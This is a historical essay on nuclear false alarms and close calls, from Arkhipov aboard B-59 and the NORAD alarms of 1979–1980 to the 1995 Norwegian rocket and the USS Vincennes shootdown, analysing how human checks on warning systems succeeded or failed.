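Leonenko is therefore the most useful witness to the order itself, and his account makes the scene on the conning tower fairly likely. The evidence for the nuclear order below deck comes mainly from Orlov, and that order is less certain. Even on the conning tower, Leonenko reported only an order to make two tubes ready, and firing would have taken another order. The National Security Archive writes that the submariners' accounts confirm a call to launch the nuclear torpedo, but Leonenko's text, as Komarov reprints it, and the Archive's own summary of Ketov's interview describe only preparing it.

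Written records do little to settle the question. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59. The Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, but they would also have left it out if nothing much had happened. Komarov explains that the crew kept a detailed log in pencil, which the navy later destroyed as a matter of routine, and that no captain would have copied an unauthorised nuclear order into the permanent log. He also contacted Savitsky's widow, who told him that her husband and Arkhipov had disagreed about the events. Either she did not say how, or Komarov did not print it. Savitsky's own version is missing, so the surviving story comes entirely from other people.

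### Did three officers have to agree?

The popular story depends on a rule that the captain, the political officer and Arkhipov all had to approve a nuclear launch. According to The National Interest's *Exposed*, the first two would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. The Effective Altruism Forum comment says B-59 was "apparently" the only one of the four submarines that needed three approvals. Peace News states the rule as fact. Savranskaya, who has interviewed several of the commanders, has said two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order.

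None of these accounts quotes a document that contains the rule, and the descriptions of the actual instructions do not fit it well:

- Arkhipov quoted point 8 of the captain's battle instructions, which allowed conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack. The passage says nothing about nuclear weapons or about other officers' consent.
- Shumkov, who had fired nuclear torpedoes in tests, said in 2002 that only the defense minister could authorise one. The political officer's job was to check the decoded message from Moscow before anyone fired. Shumkov also said that ordinary torpedoes always needed an order from the commander-in-chief, which conflicts with point 8.
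- The National Security Archive's 2012 account describes oral instructions to the captains to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.

If Shumkov was right, three officers on a submarine could not have authorised a nuclear launch even if they all agreed. If the captains had the oral instructions, it is unclear whether they needed anyone's agreement. The three-officer rule could still have existed in separate orders for the nuclear torpedo, but the evidence for it so far consists of recollections and accounts that repeat them. Russian papers on Operation Kama, the submarines' mission, might settle the question if Russia declassifies them.

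Among the crew's accounts, the closest thing to the rule is Orlov's remark that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov. But a captain can ask for advice without needing permission, and the decision Orlov describes was to surface. In Leonenko's account, Arkhipov countermanded the dive, which he could do as the senior officer aboard, rather than withholding a vote.

Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world". This is too strong for the evidence because it assumes that Savitsky would have fired, that the torpedo would have worked and that the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons. Komarov argues that sinking a destroyer with even an ordinary torpedo could have started a war that night, and point 8 arguably allowed Savitsky to fire one in self-defense. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet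 submarines*, concludes from interviews with participants that the commanders may have considered using nuclear weapons more than once during the voyage.

### A veto over a person

The crew of B-59 heard explosions through the hull, and on the bridge Savitsky saw lights and heard firing. He drew the wrong conclusion from these himself, without any automated warning or recommendation. Arkhipov's intervention was still a human veto, but of Savitsky's judgment rather than an automated alarm.

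The case is good evidence that a second person can be valuable if he has enough standing to be obeyed. In Leonenko's account, when he ordered the stern tubes prepared, a petty officer named Kalita objected that this would mean war and that the crew's fiancées were waiting at home. Leonenko swore at the men and they did as he said. Kalita was right about the danger but lacked the standing to stop the order. Arkhipov, by contrast, was senior to the captain and knew him personally.

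Arkhipov also had a clearer view because he was still on the bridge, where he could see the lamp, while Savitsky was trying to get below. This mattered because, in Arkhipov's own hypothetical, a dive would have cut the officers off from the evidence that the plane was missing on purpose. He had the chance to see the lamp partly because a signaller got stuck in a hatch. If Savitsky had got below faster, the submarine might have been under water before anyone read the message. One night cannot show how often a second officer catches the first one's mistake, a question that psychologists have studied in experiments.

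Both the danger and the restraint aboard B-59 came from humans, though people sometimes cite Arkhipov as proof that humans are safer than machines with nuclear weapons. If the oral instructions were as the Archive describes, they allowed a nuclear shot only after the Americans had holed the hull, which they had not done. A device that applied this rule literally would not have fired if its hull sensor was accurate, but a bad sensor might have registered the practice charges as hits. The incident does not show which kind of device the Soviet navy would have built.

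The case also does not show whether an officer will doubt a machine's classification when he has little other evidence, which was Petrov's problem. Arkhipov could look at the ship that was supposedly attacking him and read its signal. An officer who sees the target only on the same display as his captain has no such independent evidence.

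## Who stopped the other nuclear false alarms, and what does the record prove?

Nobody became famous for stopping the other well-known false alarms of nuclear attack. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and its computer identified the echo as Soviet missiles. In 1979 test data appeared on live American warning screens, and in 1980 a faulty chip made the same screens show missiles that did not exist. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews. Because papers have been declassified, historians know much more about the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 than about Petrov's night. Officers mostly rejected those American warnings because other sensors showed nothing. Scholars disagree about whether such checks make the system safe or whether the United States was also lucky.

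### How the United States checked a warning

NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, judges whether North America is under attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes a two-step check. Infrared satellites report a launch, and some minutes later ground radars track the missile. Sunlight, which probably caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, should not produce a radar echo. Independent confirmation is the rule that a second sensor of a different physical kind must agree before anyone believes an alarm.

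The half-hour flight of a land-based missile left time to confirm a warning and then respond. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner and destroy radars and command posts, so commanders wanted bombers ready to take off before anyone had confirmed an attack.

Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command center; and a backup in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the rest. For submarine-launched missiles, an officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD.

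If anything looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference call, of which there were three grades:

- In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared their data.
- A threat assessment conference added senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It could order protective steps, such as preparing airborne command posts for takeoff.
- A missile attack conference brought in the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

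Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences, the lowest grade, in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. In those same periods, officers called another 78 and 69 conferences to evaluate a possible threat to North America, or roughly two a week. Only four alarms in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. Separately, NORAD spokesmen estimated that a faulty computer or communications link sent out false data two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of this before June 1980.

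| Alarm | Cause | How far it went | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar echo from the moon | NORAD | Unclear, probably minutes | Someone recognised the error |
| 3 October 1979 | Probably a falling rocket body | Threat assessment conference | Minutes | No second radar agreed, and the officer held back |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data on live screens | Threat assessment conference; aircraft took off | About six minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
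| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Threat assessment conference; bombers started engines | 33 minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and displays disagreed |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Display conference; bombers started engines | 17 minutes | The same checks |
| January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Disputed, perhaps Yeltsin | About ten minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

### The moon over Greenland

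*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that on 5 October 1960, NORAD received signals from its new radar at Thule indicating a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. The computer at Thule probably paired the late echo with a recent pulse, and so calculated a much shorter distance and placed a large object just over the horizon.

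Little independent confirmation was available yet. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes Thule as the first of three radar sites with overlapping coverage. The other two came later, and the infrared satellites arrived around the end of the decade.

The sources give few details of the response. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, claims that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a once top-secret history, says only that people quickly realized the report was false. In popular accounts, an officer pointed out that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. If so, the officer was reasoning much as Petrov did about the five missiles, from what an attacker would sensibly do.

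### One radar, then a simulated war

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a submarine-launched missile that was due to land in the sea 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system", and Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

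Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo from the same day, that the Pentagon duty officer, whom he does not name, should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the country's top general. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. This was less than the full two-step check, since a second radar is the same kind of sensor as the first. His decision is still one of the clearest examples in these papers of a person using judgment against the procedure.

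Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators had found no malfunction. They had considered a falling Soviet space object, but that now looked less likely, partly because the software should have recognised one. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

The better-known alarm came on 9 November, when screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got onto the live warning display in a way that nobody could explain or reproduce. People usually say that a technician loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander wrote months later that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

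Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. It adds that radar sites told NORAD they had detected nothing, and that relations with Moscow were calm enough to make officers skeptical from the start.

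In his memoir, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, writes that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone President Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this on 9 November 1979, but it probably happened during the alarm of 3 June 1980. PBS dates the November alarm to shortly before 9 a.m., while the June alarm came at about 3 a.m., and Kimball (2019) places the call in June. Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm, so he may have merged the two events.

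NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on its live computers and had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that NORAD got a separate $16 million test facility after the alarm showed the need for one.

### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a chip costing less than fifty cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The fault was in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages, and the sensors and main warning computer were working correctly. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the messages they were sending.

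On 28 May SAC's screens briefly showed 2,020 incoming missiles, and the backup post showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, although NORAD began a technical investigation. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed on 3 June from several official chronologies, which do not always agree:

1. At 2:25 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.
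2. At 2:27 the SAC duty controller ordered the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. NORAD declared all clear a minute later, SAC's display went blank, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.
3. At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles.
4. At 2:39 the Pentagon duty officer called a display conference. His screen then apparently showed 220 missiles that had already landed. At 2:40 NORAD assessed the data as false.
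5. At 2:49 the same officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Two minutes later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
6. NORAD issued a formal "no" at 2:54, the conference ended at 2:57, and SAC ended its alert at 2:58.

Air Force staff told the senators that every post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts' displays differed from one another. If the faulty chip had put the same plausible number on every screen, the error would have been harder to catch, at least for anyone who did not look at the sensor data.

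NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, even though everyone now knew the system was producing errors. The Pentagon's conference lasted about two minutes, but SAC took another thirteen to end its alert. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, probably by mistake, since the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says officials kept the alarm below that level.

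Some doubt remains about whether the chip caused the false alarms. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Podvig adds that stray twos do not explain why displays showed six missiles on 6 June or 9,000 on 28 May.

The repairs corrected the mistakes that had let the chip do so much damage. NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages and stopped sending test messages in the format of attack messages. On 3 June, SAC's duty officer was following orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After June, his orders under most conditions were to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed first.

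### A rocket to the northern lights

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off Norway. It was a Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the notice never reached the radar crew, for unknown reasons. The crew of B-59 may also not have received the American notice about signal charges in 1962.

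Accounts differ on how far the warning went. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports that commanders told submarines to prepare for a nuclear response, and that President Boris Yeltsin received the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal. He conferred with his advisers and concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. By then, tracking it had used up most of the ten minutes that Russian procedure allowed for a decision.

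According to the Nuclear Museum, Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. But Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* notes that Podvig has found some evidence that the alarm did not reach the briefcase. R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the incident had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Chatham House, a British policy institute, uses the 1995 alarm and Petrov's as examples of human judgment under uncertainty. That description may fit the radar officers and generals who worked out where the rocket was going, but it is much less certain that the president had a decision to make.

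### Did the checks work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because the electronics made an error and the people "correctly evaluated it". A Department of Defense memo from the same month similarly accepted that the automated parts would sometimes mislead, and relied on human safeguards to catch the errors. Brown assured Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irreversible step.

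The evidence for this view is fairly good. In 1979 and 1980 officials could see that the sensors had detected no attack, and nobody convened a missile attack conference. The PBS article argues that warning satellites have been most important for reassuring leaders that no attack was coming. The protective steps were also reversible. SAC's crews started their engines, but sending them on a nuclear mission would have taken many further decisions by senior people.

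The timeline of 3 June is less reassuring than the senators' conclusion. NORAD had already rejected the data when the Pentagon officer raised the alarm to the second-highest grade. The senators explained this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. He thinks officers who had the satellite and radar data in front of them still gave great weight to random numbers because their checklists did not cover a screen that made no sense. He concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little by itself.

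Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), as the National Security Archive summarises him, that the same false alerts could have turned out worse during Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis, when officers would have been jumpier. He also thought officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that they had designed the system badly.

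A real Soviet launch nearly provided the coincidence Sagan worried about. On the night of 14 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The resulting conference ended after about five minutes. If the chip had failed that night instead of eleven weeks later, NORAD would have had real missiles on its sensors while SAC's screens showed thousands.

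The management record also supports Sagan. After the November alarm, Marshal Shulman (1979), a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, complained that such alerts were not rare and that people were complacent about them. NORAD's commander wrote on 14 March 1980 that stringent safeguards now prevented a repetition of that alarm. *False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) records that in the same month the warning system mistook a simulated target from a radar not yet in service for a real one, though the response went no further than a display conference. The chip failed in May. GAO testified in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

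The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas goes further than Sagan in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017). He argues that scholars and officials tend to treat every nuclear close call that ended safely as proof that someone was in control, which leaves no room for luck. On this view, showing that a check was present when an alarm ended does not prove that the check ended it.

Sagan and Pelopidas have the stronger argument about future alarms, mainly because one bad situation can weaken several checks at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm must pass three checks and that each check misses one alarm in 100. If the misses are unrelated, one alarm in a million gets through. But in a severe crisis, frightened people at each stage might miss one in five, and then one alarm in 125 gets through. If only 2 percent of alarms happen during such crises, about one in 6,200 gets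 through overall, roughly 160 times the rate without crises. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 all came in peacetime, so they are good evidence about how the checks work in calm conditions but almost none about how they work in a severe crisis.

Luck was only part of the explanation. The satellites detected no launches in 1980 because there were none, and for the same reason they would have detected none in a crisis either. Luck had more to do with when the faults happened and with their being crude enough to look like faults.

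### The refusals nobody remembers

Petrov and Arkhipov became famous after witnesses told their stories years later, and journalists liked them. The duty officer of 3 October 1979 appears only in a memo that the government released in full in 2013. NORAD kept no records of its equipment faults. The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until the Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. Some false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, including ones that involved NORAD, also remained almost unknown for decades.

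Anyone who studies only the famous cases will probably overestimate how often safety depended on one exceptional person. If officers rejected hundreds of other alarms without fuss, then false alarms were more common than the public thought, but it is reassuring that rejecting them was also more routine.

The record is also limited because no true alarm of a nuclear attack has ever occurred. Every refusal has therefore been correct, and the record cannot show whether a careful officer's method is better than a lazy one's. Hart and Goldwater raised a related question: could the command posts have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, since the staff would have been busy looking for the fault?

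The hardest gap in the record to correct for comes from disasters that leave nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that people will underestimate the frequency of any disaster that would have prevented them from existing. They mostly discuss natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. People can find the craters of small impacts, but a recent impact that killed everyone would leave nobody to find its crater. Nuclear war could distort the record in the same way if it left no historians. But it would probably leave survivors, some of whom would write about it, so the absence of a nuclear war from the history books is still evidence about how likely one was.

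### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

Even without such distortion, the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so hostile states have been able to fight a nuclear war for 77 years. If the yearly risk of war is a constant p, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without war | Chance of war in the next 77 years |
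|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 32% |
| 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 2% | 21% | 79% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

A run of 77 years without nuclear war has about an even chance if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and is about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1 percent. The record therefore favors the lower figure by only two to one, although a yearly risk of 1 percent makes war more likely than not within a long lifetime and a risk of 0.1 percent makes it unlikely. Someone who began by thinking that 0.1, 1 and 2 percent were equally plausible should now give them probabilities of about 58, 29 and 13 percent, which still leaves more than a 40 percent chance that the risk is 1 or 2 percent.

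The peaceful record does count heavily against a yearly risk of 5 percent or more, but a selection effect would weaken the evidence most at these high risks. If no one ever survived a nuclear war, every historian would look back on unbroken peace, even in a world with a 5 percent risk, and could not rule that figure out so easily. At low risks the effect hardly matters, because the peaceful record proves little anyway.

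The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is wrong. October 1962 was more dangerous than an ordinary month, and a few very bad weeks could account for most of the total risk. To improve the estimate, researchers would need to know how often false alarms occurred, how many checks each one passed and what the political situation was at the time. They have some of this information for the United States for about eighteen months around 1980, but mostly memoirs for the Soviet Union and Russia.

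## Why did the USS Vincennes fire on an airliner that its own radar showed climbing?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner, an Airbus bound for Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving at the ship, although the ship's computers had the correct altitude the whole time. Captain Will Rogers fired because his crew gave him wrong reports and he had little time to check them during a gun battle.

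Historians know more about these seven minutes than about Petrov's night or the scene on B-59, because the ship recorded them. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a radar to computers that can follow many aircraft at once and help the crew fire missiles at them. Its tapes preserved the computers' data from second to second and the buttons most of the operators pressed. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares these tapes with the crew's testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, worked for the general commanding American forces in the region, so this was not an outside inquiry, but its timeline is detailed enough for readers to question some of its conclusions.

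### A ship already in a fight

The United States was protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. At 10:13 that morning, Iranian time, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on small Iranian gunboats, including a group that had shot at Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:20 one of the cruiser's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, where Rogers and his officers were following both the boats and the aircraft.

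The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Eight days earlier, Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, American commanders had told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding.

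Under a standing order, ships in the Gulf also had to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late, and an operator gave it that label as it reached the water. So the suspicion began with a rule people had written, before anyone mentioned an F-14.

### Seven minutes, on tape and in testimony

Distances in the table are nautical miles from Vincennes.

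| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | A military code and a "possible F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | An inbound F-14; one officer says "possible COMAIR" |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots | One sailor remembers the altitude decreasing |
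| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Repeated reports of a descent; one sailor remembers 7,800 feet and 450 knots |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet, 380 knots | Another remembers 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots; Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first of two missiles leaves the ship; one sailor remembers 10,000 feet and falling |
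| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The missiles hit |

The airliner climbed steadily throughout its flight. Aegis received only one identifying code from it, 6760 in Mode 3, the IFF mode that civilian and military aircraft share.

Some entries in the right-hand column are recollections from days later, and memory accounts for part of the confusion. Fogarty found that one man's figure of 7,800 feet was the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit. But the crew put the main errors in writing on the day of the shootdown. At 8 p.m. the ship's official report still described an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the public a similar account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his mistakes about the speed, altitude, flight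 path and transponder signals, all of which Fogarty later corrected.

Meanwhile, Vincennes's operators repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio to turn away, describing it by its course, speed and correct altitude. They gave the altitude as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 10:22. Anyone who had listened to these warnings in order would have heard that the aircraft was climbing.

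The pilot did not answer, which the crew took as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the distress frequency. Even if the pilot heard the warnings, he may not have realised they were for him. Two of the warnings on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter" and an "Iranian F-14".

### How the airliner became an F-14

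The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable when the aircraft appeared. Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50, so it did not match an aircraft taking off at 10:17. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, adds that the room was dark and that Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The supervisor also queried the aircraft's transponder from a separate panel, which picked up replies only from a certain distance that he set by hand. He set the distance to that of Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. His console still had the airliner selected, but the panel was now picking up replies from the airfield the plane had left, and he attributed them to the airliner.

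At about 10:20 the panel briefly showed a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface. Aegis, which matched replies to tracks automatically, never recorded that code for the airliner, and a colleague who queried the aircraft again got only Mode 3.

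The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Within the same minute, another crew member typed "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on a large screen in front of the captain. Officers who glanced at the screen then saw a label that looked as if the system had generated it. Several people also remembered hearing of an F-14 from the ship's signals-intelligence room, but the operator there denied reporting one.

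### How a climb became a descent

The large screens showed each aircraft's position and speed, but they could not show its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, an officer had to select the aircraft on his own console and read a small panel of text. The panel gave only the current altitude, so he had to compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

Rogers kept his attention on the gunboats and relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him for information about the aircraft. The adviser relied in turn on the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept calling out updates on the voice circuit, eventually shouting them. According to Fogarty, the range and altitude reported to Rogers were correct until about 10:23:45, when the airliner was 15 miles away. The coordinator then began to report a descent, and Rogers turned the firing key about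 twenty seconds later.

Fogarty attributed the coordinator's error to "scenario fulfillment", the unconscious fitting of information to an event one already expects. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14, the aircraft was ignoring warnings, and an attack seemed the natural next step. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested this interpretation after the hearings closed. It is plausible, but nobody tested it, and it is hard to see how anyone could have.

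The Department of Defense report also suggests a simpler mistake. The aircraft's distance was falling, so the coordinator may have misread it as the altitude, or he may have called out only distances. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have taken miles for thousands of feet.

Rogers had a different explanation, based on the track number. Vincennes first followed the airliner as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, followed it as 4131. The ships shared their tracks over a data link, and at 10:18 Vincennes's computer recognised the duplicate and kept 4131. Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, which Cox identifies as an American jet descending toward its carrier. By Rogers's account, he asked what 4474 was doing, meaning the airliner, and was told that it was descending at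 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

Fogarty rejected the idea of a mix-up on the data link because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131. That is true, but Rogers's point was about the airliner's old number, 4474. Fogarty's own timeline includes the change of number and shows that an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. The jet using that number by then was flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, and the airliner never came near that speed before Vincennes launched its missiles.

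*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, statistically compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections. It concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. Dotterway had interviewed Rogers, who stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the recorded speed does not depend on his account. A later paper, *The Vincennes incident*, also treats confusion over the track numbers as a possible explanation.

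The timing is a problem for this theory. The tapes show that the system dropped 4474 about forty seconds after the operator had called it up, by 10:23:45 at the latest. The coordinator was only starting to tell Rogers about a descent by then, and 4474 could no longer be looked up. The mix-up fits better with the memory of the sailor who recalled the altitude decreasing while the aircraft was 20 to 25 miles away, at about 10:22. Perhaps someone read the wrong aircraft's data then, and the coordinator's expectations made the mistake persist after the number was gone.

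### Did the mistakes change the outcome?

Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data, but judged that he had acted prudently on the information people gave him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the investigators recommended a letter of censure for the air-warfare adviser, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against it. Carlucci said the errors had not been crucial, even taken together.

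Crowe gave the fullest argument for this view in his endorsement of the report. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" under the standing order and would still have been flying toward the ship without answering. He added that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could have attacked whether or not it was climbing. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, thought instead that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

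Crist has the better case. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of a fighter. He was evidently still weighing the evidence, so a correct report of a steady climb could have made him hesitate further. But he could not have waited much longer, because his missiles became less effective inside ten miles.

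Cox asks whether Vincennes needed to be in this position at all, a question Fogarty largely leaves aside. Earlier that morning, Rogers had taken the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, and his squadron commander had countermanded the move. Rogers turned back toward the gunboats when the helicopter came under fire, and followed them into Iranian waters against standing orders. The government initially removed the entry into Iranian waters from the public version of the report. Some other officers thought Rogers had created his own emergency, which would mean that his shortage of time came partly from choices he had made before the airliner took off.

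### The refusals that nearly happened

At about 10:21 an officer who had watched the aircraft rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the warning. The officer was probably the one Rogers had stationed behind him to keep a log. The log-keeper had no console but could see the adviser's, including the altitude that the adviser never checked.

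His remark gave Rogers a conclusion without the evidence for it. If he had said that the aircraft was climbing, Rogers's adviser could have confirmed it at a glance. Rogers had also weakened the check that might have caught the error by bringing his best air-defense officer to sit beside him as adviser, which left a less experienced officer to coordinate the ship's air defense. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on the coordinator's reports.

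Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, had the authority to refuse Vincennes permission to fire. At 10:21 the ship's crew told him that they intended to fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, on condition that they warned the aircraft first. His command ship had no working data link to show him the track, so he knew only what the crew had told him and had no independent reason to refuse.

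USS Sides's own radar showed the aircraft climbing, and its equipment read the civilian-type code almost correctly. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had ordered his crew to aim a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which might have made a fighter pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. According to Cox, Carlson judged that it was an airliner but did not report this because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own.

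The Department of Defense report describes Carlson's judgment more narrowly. He considered the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to Sides and it was emitting no fighter radar. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He could have judged the aircraft harmless to his ship without concluding that it was civilian, so he may have been less certain of that at the time than later accounts suggest.

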